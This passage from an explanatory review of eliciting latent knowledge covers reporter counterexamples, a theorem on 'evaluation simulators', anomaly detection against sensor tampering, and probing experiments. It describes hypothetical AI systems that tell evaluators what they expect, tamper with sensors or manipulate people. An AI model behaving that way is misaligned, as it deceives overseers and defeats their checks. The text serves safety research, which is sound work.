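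Abram Demski proposed using the reporter to edit the predictor. Developers would make the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter output, for example, that the diamond has been stolen. They would then rerun the later computation and ask people whether the reporter's other answers are consistent with a theft. A bad reporter could check one part of the state for edits and treat any edit there as a coded instruction. It would then describe whatever a person would expect after a theft, so its answers would be completely consistent.

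Other entrants proposed training a series of predictors, each slightly stronger than the last, and adjusting the reporter at each step. Translation may be the simplest method for a weak predictor, and small adjustments might preserve it. This fails if a predictor starts to forecast in an entirely new way, for example by switching from reasoning about gliders in the Game of Life to reasoning about individual cells. The translator would then need a complete second set of translation rules, even if the new method contributed very little to the forecasts at first. Adding a simulator for the new part could be simpler, producing a reporter that translates some of the predictor's knowledge and imitates what people would say about the rest.

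Nearly all of these counterexamples assume a predictor for which simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating. The simulator can then use an additional trick and still get a lower penalty than the translator. Because they share this assumption, most of the counterexamples would fail together if translation turned out to be simple and fast in real networks.

### An impossibility theorem

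*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a formal version of the tie between the two reporters. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and for its utility, the score it is trained to maximise. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it decides.

The running example is an AI system that receives a weather report with the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine, Y, affects these measurements but isn't in the report. The developers don't observe it either, so the diagram has no arrow from Y to the utility.

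Friedl and colleagues distinguish honesty from truthfulness. An answer is truthful if it matches the actual value of Y. It is honest if it is the value that the agent itself considers most probable after observing o:

$$\Pr_A(Y = y \mid o) \ \ge\ \Pr_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible value } \hat{y}$$

The subscript A means that the probabilities come from the agent's own model. A football referee whose linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time is honest but not truthful when he repeats one of their mistakes. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the difference between honesty and truthfulness disappears for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine Y, because its best guess is then always right. Rewarding true answers can therefore encourage honesty during training, but the agent may still behave differently outside training.

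In the model, an evaluator scores each answer by whether it matches the evaluator's own best guess. An agent that always gives the answer the evaluator believes is an "evaluation simulator", a more general version of the human simulator. An agent is "robustly capable" in the training conditions if it earns the highest possible expected score in each of them. A training strategy is "indifferent" between robustly capable agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

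The main theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in the training conditions but makes some elsewhere. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The weather reporter example, with some invented details, illustrates the proof. Suppose the evaluator calls a day sunny whenever the temperature is above 15 °C, and this is always correct in the country that supplies the training reports. The agent could aim to give either the most probable value of Y or the evaluator's answer. Both goals lead to the same answers on every training report. An evaluation simulator, which pursues the second goal everywhere, therefore still earns the highest score in training, and an indifferent strategy may produce one. Suppose the agent then receives a report from a tropical country, with a temperature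 of 25 °C and heavy rain all day. An honest agent concludes from the rain that the day probably wasn't sunny, but the evaluation simulator answers "sunny" because the evaluator would.

If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, *every* robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. This is compatible with Christiano and colleagues' view that training could tolerate a few wrong labels, because "robustly capable" requires the highest possible score, whereas training with a penalty can accept a slightly lower one. In the first row of the table, the translator's J is 0.30 lower than the simulator's, and would still be lower if wrong labels raised the translator's loss by 0.20.

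The theorem covers much less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training can produce a simulator, but not how likely that is. It doesn't apply to a training strategy whose penalty reliably ranks the translator first, because such a strategy isn't indifferent. Ordinary training might also favour honest agents for reasons nobody has established yet. The theorem would then reflect what developers don't know more than what is likely to happen, but correct feedback alone would still not guarantee them an honest agent.

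Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers use the same variables, and acknowledge that this leaves out ontology mismatch. They ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model. With shared variables, a translator only has to look up the right node, so a complexity penalty would probably select it. The tie therefore doesn't depend on ontology mismatch, but the main counterexample to the complexity penalty does.

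### Finding a reading that makes the labels true

Even a guarantee that the reporter translates might not be enough, because the reporter might interpret words differently than people do. In model theory, a branch of logic, sentences are true or false under an interpretation, which assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each predicate. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. Here, the sentences are people's labels and the objects are parts of the predictor. Training rewards a reporter for making the labels true, and the reporter may do this with an interpretation in which "diamond" refers to something other than diamonds.

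Some of these interpretations would be accidents. Suppose a predictor had 10¹³ yes-or-no features that behaved like independent coin flips. About ten million of them would match any set of 20 labels by chance, but with 100 labels we would expect none to match. More labels help a lot, and so does penalizing complexity, which makes training less likely to produce a reporter that fits the labels by combining features in elaborate ways.

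But an interpretation can also fit without any accident, because a reporter could predict what a person would say and then choose an interpretation of the predictor's state that makes that answer true. It would technically be translating, but it would give the same answers as the human simulator. Requiring it to use one interpretation for every question and every run would rule out the crudest version of this, but it could still interpret "diamond" as whatever the predictor represents as looking like a diamond to people.

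The seven criteria for knowledge are a partial answer because they require a feature that tracks the fact and improves the forecasts. An interpretation that someone constructs afterwards plays no part in the forecasts, so it doesn't describe what the predictor knows. The criteria help explain which interpretation is right, but they don't give developers a way to train for it.

Developers could instead train the reporter on the judgements of specialists who study the predictor's internal workings and follow each feature from when it first appears in training. Unlike labels based on video, these labels would contain evidence about the predictor itself. The reporter would still copy the specialists' systematic mistakes, and the specialists would first have to understand far more of a network than anyone could when Christiano and colleagues wrote.

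### Explaining the forecast

The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes a way to locate hidden structure in a model by searching for the reason parts of its output are correlated. For example, suppose the predictor gives a 90 per cent chance that the camera will show a diamond at each of ten moments. If the ten images were independent, the chance of a diamond in all ten would be about 35 per cent, but a good predictor puts it close to 90. Something in its computation must account for the difference, and in ordinary runs this is its representation of a diamond that stays where it is.

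The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* turns this idea into a test for tampering. Developers would first find an explanation of why the predictor forecasts a diamond in ordinary runs. When the system proposes a new plan, they would check whether the same explanation accounts for the new forecast. If the forecast instead depends on a photograph in front of the lens, the explanation doesn't account for it, and they would reject the plan. The developers only have to distinguish the usual reason for a forecast from an unusual one. This doesn't require a reporter, so it avoids the tie between translator and simulator.

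ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation when it proposed this. Requiring proofs about a large neural network would be too demanding, so ARC looked for a formal account of heuristic arguments, which give a best estimate that later arguments can overturn. The basic rule is to treat quantities as independent until someone finds a reason they are related. Xu discusses this work in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, and Filan (2023) describes the hope that formalizing such reasoning would allow a mathematical definition of a "mechanistic anomaly".

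An explanation can be too general or too detailed to be useful. "Each frame looks like the one before" explains the forecast in ordinary runs, but it explains a photograph equally well, so it would never reveal the trick. An explanation that mentions the exact lighting in the vault would fail whenever someone changed a bulb, setting off false alarms that the owner would soon learn to ignore.

One criticism of the approach is that no counterexample could refute it. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is gone while the usual explanation of its forecast still holds. But if the predictor uses that knowledge to make the forecast, the usual explanation fails by definition. The criticism is fair if the approach is treated as a discovery about knowledge. As a practical method, the approach can still fail, because developers may be unable to find explanations or check them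 on new plans.

Outside ARC, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested a simpler version, in which detectors use a model's internal features to flag data that differ from the training data. The detectors worked very well on some tasks but not on others. They did not use the kind of formal explanations ARC wants, so the results are only indirect evidence about its proposal.

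The Alignment Research Center now describes its research as producing formal mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director calls the plan to find such explanations and use them against misalignment "an ambitious bet". Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* gives the current target as estimating properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as one could by running it on random samples.

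Sampling is hard to beat as a way to estimate common behaviour, but it works poorly for rare behaviour. If a network does something disastrous on one input in a million, a test on 10,000 random inputs will miss it 99 per cent of the time. An estimate based on how the network works could in principle detect the risk without a single example of the failure. ARC's target is much simpler than explaining why a predictor expects to see a diamond, and researchers can measure progress towards it on small networks where they already know the right answer.

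## Would true answers to plain questions be enough?

If one of these methods worked, the vault's owner could get a true answer to any plain question about what her AI system predicts, such as whether a plan leaves the diamond on its pedestal. But whether a plan leads to a good future is a much more abstract question. The answer depends on events decades away, on things she has no words for, and on what she values. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an alien form of life, which might matter morally for reasons that require concepts nobody has yet.

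They still think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation, which covers only plain questions, is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. The system doesn't need to know what a good future is, as long as it keeps people safe and leaves them free to learn and change their minds. People can answer the hard questions later, when they are wiser. If things are going well, checking that people are safe shouldn't involve borderline cases either. If it is unclear whether someone counts as alive or healthy, something has already gone wrong, and the owner can reject the plan without settling which word applies. Rejecting every such plan is probably too strict, since a person might welcome a brain implant that makes "healthy" hard to define, but a cautious system could leave such choices to her.

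### Asking why something looks normal

If a forecast shows people living ordinary lives, the simplest explanation is that they are fine and the camera works. But the camera might be pointing at a film, lifelike machines or actors trained to look happy. In each case, the scene looks normal only because someone worked to make it look that way. The owner only needs to learn that the simplest explanation is false.

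When people could argue about whether a word applies, Christiano and colleagues likewise replace the question about the word with one about causes.

| Case | Question about the word | Question about causes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces a chair piece by piece within a minute | Is it the same chair? | Does it look the same because nothing happened to it? |
| An AI system makes a strawberry from scratch | Is it a strawberry? | Did it grow on a strawberry plant? |
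| Ten guests fall ill after a party, and people blame bad air, or "miasma" | Was there miasma? | Did the thing that usually makes groups of people ill do so here? |
| A machine in Bob's brain makes him say that Paris is the capital of France | Is this Bob's answer? | Did he say it because he learned it at school? |

For the chair, the answer to the question about causes is simply "no", but the strawberry takes more questions. If it came from a plant, the owner can ask where the plant came from, then where its seed came from, and so on. If the strawberry has an ordinary history, the answers eventually lead back to a plant that everyone agrees was a strawberry plant and that existed before the AI system did anything unusual. If the strawberry was made from scratch, the system may only be able to say that something happened which the owner wouldn't understand, but from that she can conclude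 that its history is unusual.

The concept in the miasma case is partly wrong, because the people asking the questions believe that bad air causes flu, while the AI system knows that a virus does. Christiano and colleagues would not count a wrong answer about miasma against a method, because the concept is too vague. Ideally, though, the system would say that miasma was present if the virus had spread through the party, since the virus causes the pattern people have noticed. If a terrorist had poisoned everyone on the guest list, it should say there was no miasma, even though the same people fell ill.

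Bob's case shows a limit of narrow elicitation. If someone asks him for a random number and tiny machines in his brain make him say "7", the system may call his choice random. People have no explanation of why he would pick 7, so the machines don't make any of their beliefs false. People do have an explanation of why he says "Paris", and it would be false if a machine had taken over his memory.

Questions about causes also have borderline cases, such as whether "nothing" has happened to the chair if someone tightens a loose screw on it. But these cases seem less worrying, because a small and ordinary cause is unlikely to hide a disaster.

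### When the predictor stops keeping track

Even a perfect translator can give the wrong answer to a plain question if the predictor no longer represents the fact being asked about. *Is ELK enough?* describes a plan that permanently tampers with every sensor and feeds in whatever it would have shown if the system had done nothing. The real diamond then makes no difference to the forecast, so an efficient predictor might use its only "diamond" variable for the simulated diamond. The translator would then answer "yes" regardless of where the real diamond was.

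The owner can avoid this mistake by asking whether anyone has tampered with the sensors. The predictor has to represent the tampering, because otherwise it would base its predictions of the sensor readings on the real diamond, which no longer affects them.

In another plan, the system builds an AI that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can forecast that the camera will keep showing a diamond, but not what the AI will do, much as a chess player can expect to lose to Magnus Carlsen without knowing his moves. The predictor may therefore have no information about tampering, so the owner would have to ask whether the plan builds an AI that could tamper. She could expose each of these plans by asking the right question, but she may not know in advance which questions to ask.

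One commenter replies that a system can't betray anyone using knowledge it doesn't have. According to the post, however, the part of the system that chooses plans may know more than the predictor. The commenter suggests building both parts on the same network and letting the reporter read all of it. The post's author agrees that the examples would not apply to that design, and takes them to show a limit of designs in which the reporter can't see how the system chooses its plans.

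### Leaving the hard questions to later people

To choose between actions, the system still needs a score for each one. Christiano and colleagues sketch a procedure that derives this score from plain questions, without asking anyone today to judge the distant future:

1. The system considers many actions and predicts the world each would lead to. Most of these worlds contain a version of the owner as she would be tomorrow.
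2. She asks plain questions about what happened to each version over the next 24 hours, and picks the one whose decisions she would trust most. If one version had dinner and another missed a meal because the system left a door unlocked, she would probably pick the one who ate.
3. The system predicts whom that person would pick in turn, using the same kind of questions, and repeats this step many times.
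4. It takes the action that the last person in the sequence would like best.

If T_h(h′) is how much person h would trust h′ to decide, and V_h(a) is how much h likes action a, the procedure in a world without chance is

$$H_{t+1} = \arg\max_{h'} T_{H_t}(h'), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a V_{H_{\text{last}}}(a)$$

Each person in the sequence judges only the near future, but later people understand things the owner does not. The owner doesn't have to pick herself, and might choose someone else if she were about to die or thought that person wiser.

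The owner's choice is the only one made by a real person, because the system has to predict all the others. Christiano and colleagues hope it will recognise that people in the distant future would be unhappy to find themselves powerless, though they don't expect it to predict in any detail what those people will think. The system would then keep people safe, gather resources that are useful for many purposes, and let people decide later how to use them.

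This depends on four assumptions. Keeping people safe and fairly happy must be relatively easy, even while the system carries out complicated plans to gain influence. People must be content with AI systems that mostly wait for them to work out what is good. The system's reasoning about what people want must be at least as good as the reasoning in the 2021 report. The people involved must be reasonable and able to follow such reasoning. The assumption about safety looks the most fragile, because a war or an engineered pandemic could make protecting people very hard just when AI systems are competing for influence.

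Christiano and colleagues present the procedure as a rough illustration and list several open problems. When outcomes depend on chance, each person has to choose among probability distributions over successors, and someone has to decide how to combine the successors' views. A later person may be stuck in a bad situation and wish the system had acted differently earlier. The system also has to answer questions about what people would say after actions it may never take.

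Small errors could also add up. If each daily choice had a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking someone with badly distorted values, the chance of never picking such a person would be about 69 per cent over ten years and below 3 per cent over a century. Christiano and his co-authors answer that people already run this risk, since their choices today affect who they will be tomorrow. But in ordinary life nobody searches through thousands of possible future selves for the one who seems most trustworthy. Such a search tends to find people who seem more trustworthy than they are. Christiano and his co-authors acknowledge this danger in a footnote to the 2021 report and suggest that it may sometimes be better to delegate to a range of people than to a single favourite.

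### Manipulation that leaves no plain facts

The owner can check whether tomorrow's version of herself has eaten, but she can't check whether a clever conversation has changed what she will conclude in five years. Narrow elicitation can't help, because it doesn't distinguish a plan that works for reasons she can't understand from one that works by chance.

Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement, designed by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible. Five years after watching it, a woman decides to devote her life to making paperclips. Nothing in those five years looks wrong to her. But she could have seen any of many other advertisements instead, and beforehand she would not have cared which one. After nearly any of the others, she would think a future full of paperclips is bad.

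They therefore suggest averaging over possible lives that look equally good to her in advance. As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 such lives. She rates the paperclip future at 0.1 in 999 of them and at 1 in the life with the marketer's advertisement. If the system uses only the life that actually happens, and that is the one with the advertisement, the paperclip future scores 1. Averaging over all 1,000 lowers the score to about 0.10, without anyone having to work out how the advertisement changed her mind.

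The averaging fails when the actual situation is unusual for a good reason. Suppose people could breathe twenty mixtures of gases without noticing a difference, but nineteen would slowly drive them mad. The average would then mostly reflect the opinions of people who had gone mad. Christiano and colleagues would let the system depart from the average if one situation is much closer to the conditions people are adapted to. This seems sensible, but the system would need to know which conditions matter for human thinking, and narrow elicitation doesn't supply that knowledge.

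The AI system could also manipulate people itself. Making future people pleased with everything may be easier than earning money for them in a competitive economy. To remove this incentive, a person from one possible future would judge a different one, so that making people easy to please would not improve their own world's score. But this person may want different things from anyone living in the future they judge. The averaging also requires predicting what would have happened if other people, including attackers, had acted differently. Christiano and his co-authors say it is very unclear whether developers could get these predictions from the system, and call the whole approach their "current best guess".

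### Do plain facts determine how a concept extends?

Alex Flint, who also worked on *Is ELK enough?*, and several colleagues have raised a more basic objection. In Robert Miles's summary, labels for objective questions can't determine how people's concepts apply to situations far from the labelled ones. When people meet something new enough, they revise their concepts in ways that depend on their values, which the labels deliberately leave out.

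Flint gives the example of a paragliding event whose organisers had to separate licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. A very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers could reasonably have classified the newcomer in several ways, and they chose one that suited their purposes. Armstrong's concept of model splintering describes the same kind of ambiguity.

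Flint and his co-authors try to turn this into an argument against any automatic method that learns a reporter from easy cases and comes with two guarantees. One guarantee is that the reporter never says "yes" when the truth is "no", although it may wrongly say "no". The other is that it correctly says "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. The method only has to work with a suitable predictor, meaning one whose intermediate results would yield such a reporter through some simple function. The argument then runs as follows:

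1. People label a set of easy cases without making any mistakes.
2. The method uses these labels to find a reporter that meets both guarantees.
3. The reporter's "yes" answers are always right, so developers can add the new cases to the easy set and trust them as much as people's own labels.
4. They train another predictor, perhaps on different sensor data, and apply the method again to the larger set.
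5. If they can always find a suitable predictor while any case remains, the process stops only when it has covered every case in which the question has an objective answer.
6. Some of these cases are so strange that people would have to extend their concepts to deal with them, and the right extension depends on their values.
7. The original labels contained no information about values, so the final reporter could not have got it from them. Such a method is therefore probably impossible.

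Flint and his co-authors acknowledge that they have no formal proof of impossibility and have not shown that the process converges. Even if the argument succeeded, people could still study a predictor piece by piece and learn to recognise their own concepts in it.

One commenter objects to step 5 with an example about classifying essays. In it, each new reporter deletes one blank space from the end of an essay and then applies the previous reporter. Each reporter can therefore handle one more trailing space than the last, so the set of essays that can be classified keeps growing, but it never includes an essay that is hard for any other reason. Flint accepts that the argument may need a stronger guarantee, such as solving a certain share of the remaining cases in every round.

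Other commenters deny that developers can always find a suitable predictor, which step 5 also assumes. Repeating a method can't create information, so anything the final reporter gets right must already follow from the labels, the sensor data and the method's assumptions. Flint agrees, but replies that nobody knows how much information the easy cases contain. If they contain enough, the repeated rounds are a slow way to extract it.

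Step 3 requires certainty, which no realistic method provides. If one added label in a thousand is wrong, the chance that 5,000 added labels are all correct is below 1 per cent. Flint suggests training several reporters on different kinds of sensor data and trusting only the answers they share, but the reporters could still share mistakes. Another commenter proposes giving each new label less confidence than the ones it came from, an answer Flint approves of. Confidence then falls as the reporter moves away from the easy cases, which removes the paradox.

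The most important reply for narrow elicitation denies step 6. A case that people need their values to settle isn't objective, so it never belonged in the set. A reporter could answer "unclear" in such cases, and a system looking for plans with a definite "yes" would avoid them. Flint responds that knowing when to answer "unclear" also depends on values.

His example is a robotic operation that turns a dog into its own mirror image. All its organs work, but its molecules are reversed too, so it can't live on any food on Earth and starves. The system shouldn't confidently say that this dog is healthy. But a diamond is just as good after being mirrored, and moving or turning either one does no harm. How would a system learn from ordinary cases which changes matter to the owner?

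Another commenter denies step 7, because easy cases contain some information about what people care about. If every pilot in the data has both a license and experience or has neither, a system could detect that the two always go together and give no answer about a pilot with only one. This is a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't solve the dog problem. Ordinary data also contain no mirrored diamonds, so the system would have to give no answer in both cases or have a way to identify the only one that matters.

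Refusing in both cases may be acceptable. The mirrored dog's healthy appearance isn't caused by an ordinary dog having gone on living, so asking about causes reveals the operation without any information about values. It also raises an alarm about the mirrored diamond, which does the owner little harm. Such alarms do much more harm when she wants something new. In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's later proposal to detect unusual causes, a reader objects that important cases typically involve "wanting to do things for unusual reasons", and gives the example of a safe cure for cancer. Patients would recover for a reason that appears nowhere in the earlier data, and someone would have to decide whether to accept it.

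The owner can make that decision herself by asking further plain questions. She may never have heard of mirror-image molecules, but she can ask whether the dog will be alive in a month. Many harms eventually have effects that anyone can understand, even if not everyone can understand their causes. The paperclip advertisement is harder to catch because it has no such effect.

### Goals that plain questions can't score

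Narrow elicitation works best for hidden facts. If a medical system has detected a tumour that no doctor has seen, a true answer to "Does she have a tumour?" provides the missing test.

When the goal is to preserve something, a question about its history can often take the place of a definition. For example, the owner of a chair can learn that it is untouched without defining "chair". Someone who wants a new kind of chair cannot rely on history, and needs either a person to judge the result or a system that has learned the concept. The Alignment Research Center hopes its search for the reasons behind correlations could find even the concept "strawberry" in a model of quantum physics. That would help in judging new strawberries, although people might still disagree about whether unusual ones count.

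When the goal is a matter of judgement, such as good philosophy, plain questions can expose cheating, like a copied argument or an invented quotation. But two honest essays may pass every such check and still differ greatly in quality. The delegation procedure would keep philosophers alive and let them go on arguing, perhaps for centuries. A developer who wants to reward the better essay this year can't wait for them, and would have to trust a prediction of what they will eventually conclude or ask somebody now.

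## What have experiments on eliciting hidden knowledge found?

Researchers cannot directly measure how well a method elicits facts that no person knows, because they have nothing to check its answers against. To simulate this situation, they choose questions whose answers they know, keep some or all of those answers out of the training data, and test whether the method can still get them from a language model.

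Several studies report a score called AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

### What a linear probe can pick up

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in such a list h by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability with the logistic function σ:

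$$p(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

To train a probe, researchers collect activations for statements they have labelled true or false, then adjust the weights w and the constant b until p is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The language model doesn't change. A probe is too simple to simulate a person, so if it gives good answers, the information must already be in the activations. But like a reporter, the probe could learn what people believe instead of what is true.

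In an invented example, a model reads accounts of what happened in a vault and has two relevant activations. The first is +1 if the diamond is there and −1 if it isn't. The second is +3 if the evaluator believes the diamond is there and −3 if she doesn't. The developers can label only the clear cases, in which her belief is correct. The probe therefore trains on (1, 3) with the label "yes" and (−1, −3) with the label "no".

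Any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 3 give these cases the same probabilities, 0.95 and 0.05. Training usually penalizes large weights, and the smallest weights that meet this condition are 0.3 and 0.9. The resulting probe mostly follows the evaluator's belief because that activation is larger. When a thief leaves a perfect fake, the activations are (−1, 3), the weighted sum is 2.4, and the probe gives a probability of 0.92 that the diamond is there. If the sizes of the two activations were reversed, the same training would give the fake a probability of 0.08, so the labels don't determine which result we get.

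The developers can also ask the evaluator what she believes, even in cases where she is wrong, and use her answers to remove her belief from the activations. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this method that uses sensor readings in place of beliefs.

Suppose the developers have many unlabelled cases, and the diamond is a fake in 20 per cent of the cases where she believes it is there. The average activations are (0.6, 3) when she believes the diamond is there and (−1, −3) when she doesn't, so the difference is (1.6, 6). If the developers delete this direction and retrain the probe on the clear cases, its weights must be in the ratio 15 to −4.

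| Case | Activations | Ordinary probe | Probe after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is there | (1, 3) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A thief took it in plain view | (−1, −3) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A thief left a perfect fake | (−1, 3) | 0.92 | below 0.01 |

The second probe detects the fake even though nobody labelled one, but only because the unlabelled cases include some fakes. Without those fakes, the difference would be (2, 6), and deleting that direction would also delete everything that distinguishes the clear cases from each other.

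### Truth as consistency

In 2022, a group at Berkeley and Peking University tried to find truth in a model's activations without any labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No". They first subtract the average activations for each ending, so that a probe can't simply detect the last word. They then train the probe to give the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that make this quantity small:

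$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes answering 0.5 to everything. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The formula doesn't determine which of the two groups of answers is the true one, so Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and took the better result.

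Across ten datasets and five models, the probe was right 71.2 per cent of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and a probe trained on labelled examples reached 83.7 per cent. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The probe's accuracy on the same model was 83.8 per cent, compared with 82.1 before.

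A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the consistency test isn't specific to truth, because any yes-or-no property of the questions can pass it perfectly. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to every question with an even number of letters, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 to every other question, which would make both terms of the formula zero. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can express it, so they also ran experiments.

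In the first, they added the word "Banana" to a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half. The probes were supposed to classify the reviews as positive or negative, but their accuracy fell to 50 per cent. Many instead detected the added word perfectly.

They then replaced the random word with a sentence giving a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and ignored the review. In a subtler version, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies, and the rest gave the right ones, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights. Two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answers in this version.

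These results look very much like what a human simulator would produce, but Farquhar and colleagues offer another explanation. The probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the text, which requires no representation of what she believes. A probe trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained information about the right answer. The experiments show that consistency is too weak a criterion to pick it out. Farquhar and colleagues expect stronger consistency tests to have the same problem, since a person's beliefs are mostly consistent too.

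### A vault written in Python

Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research wanted a test closer to the vault, so they wrote one in code. Each example is a short program that starts with a diamond in a list. A protector and a robber then take several actions, and three measurements check the contents' shine, their hardness, and whether their printed description includes the word "Diamond". A program can remove the diamond and still pass all three checks, for instance by leaving an equally hard rock and overwriting the functions that report the shine and the description.

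The training data included 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 others. Of the second group, 10 per cent were fakes and 40 per cent were real diamonds that passed every check. Roger and colleagues first trained a model to predict the measurements, much like the predictor in the SmartVault. They then tried to distinguish the real diamonds from the fakes without any labels for fakes.

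Besides deleting the direction of the measurements, they tried to learn from failed attempts at tampering. If the shine and hardness are right but the description isn't, something unusual has probably happened. A probe that learns to recognise such disagreements might also recognise tampering that makes all three measurements look right.

Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault programs. It is less clear how close they came to a probe trained on the true labels, because the paper calls the gap large in one place and small in another. For a second dataset, GPT-4 wrote stories about AI systems that either earned a required profit or forged the evidence for it. The probe for disagreements did best on these stories but was far from perfect. Probes trained only on the trusted stories tended to rate the forgeries above the real profits.

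The results were worst on the most realistic task, telling whether a function that passes its tests is actually correct. None of the techniques came much closer to the ceiling than the baselines did, partly because the models were bad at this task even with true labels. The dataset also had no failed tampering attempts that left strong evidence behind. Roger and colleagues wrote the vault's possible tricks by hand, so the benchmark doesn't test what happens when a system searches for tricks that get past a particular detector.

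### Alice's answers and Bob's

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, set up the choice between truth and output more directly. They trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". On addition problems, for example, the models were trained to accept a result in Bob's prompts only if its first digit was one too high. Eight models and twelve sets of questions gave 96 "quirky" models.

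They then trained linear probes only on Alice's easy questions, where "the statement is true" and "the model will call the statement true" fit the labels equally well. The two differ on Bob's questions, so testing the probes on his hard questions shows which one they learned.

To score the probes, Mallen and colleagues used performance gap recovered, the share of the distance between a poor result and the best available one that a method covers:

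$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

A probe that had learned Bob's mistakes scored an AUROC of 0.53, and a probe trained on Alice's true answers scored 0.87. The best probe trained on easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, recovering about 75 per cent of the gap between those two scores. It recovered 89 per cent when the questions were no harder than those it was trained on. Probes for the model's knowledge therefore still worked when the model gave wrong answers.

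The results depended heavily on the layer. Probes on the middle layers usually gave the true answer, but probes on later layers sometimes gave Bob's. This makes sense if the model first computes the right answer and then prepares the answer it will give. To choose a layer without labels for Bob's questions, Mallen and colleagues took the earliest one where a probe did nearly as well as the best probe on questions like those it was trained on.

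Contrast-consistent search did better here than one might expect from the film reviews. Trained on Alice's easy questions, it recovered 54 per cent of the gap and rarely gave Bob's answers. The supposed advantage of a method without labels is that it can train on all the questions, but when it did, it recovered only 15 per cent. The wording of the questions also affected the results. For the model Mistral 7B, the average over all methods fell from 63 to 41 per cent when training used many phrasings instead of one.

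Bob is an easy test case because his mistakes follow simple rules and the model learned them through a small adjustment on top of what it already knew. A model that learned throughout its training what would convince an evaluator might not keep the true answer and the convincing one as clearly separate.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

Probes don't change the model's own answers. Developers could instead train the model on labels they know to be imperfect and hope that it learns what the labels were supposed to mean. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on true labels, had it label new questions, and trained a much larger model on those labels. To measure the outcome, they introduced "performance gap recovered". The gap is the difference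 between the small model's accuracy and the accuracy the large model reaches when trained on true labels, and the measure is the fraction of that gap the large model closes when trained on the small model's labels.

With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 language tasks. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost nothing. Students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap when predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, which is the task closest to how developers train a reward model.

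The students outperformed their supervisors but also copied some of their mistakes, which Burns and colleagues inferred from how often the two agreed. If a supervisor is right on 70 per cent of questions and its student agrees with it on 80 per cent, the student must repeat the supervisor's mistakes on at least 10 per cent of the questions, or a third of all the mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned to match the faulty labels more closely. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that point requires the true labels. Burns and colleagues would expect a student with unlimited training data to imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap.

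To discourage the student from copying the supervisor's mistakes, the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. It helped little or did harm on some tasks, particularly when supervisor and student were close in size. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them.

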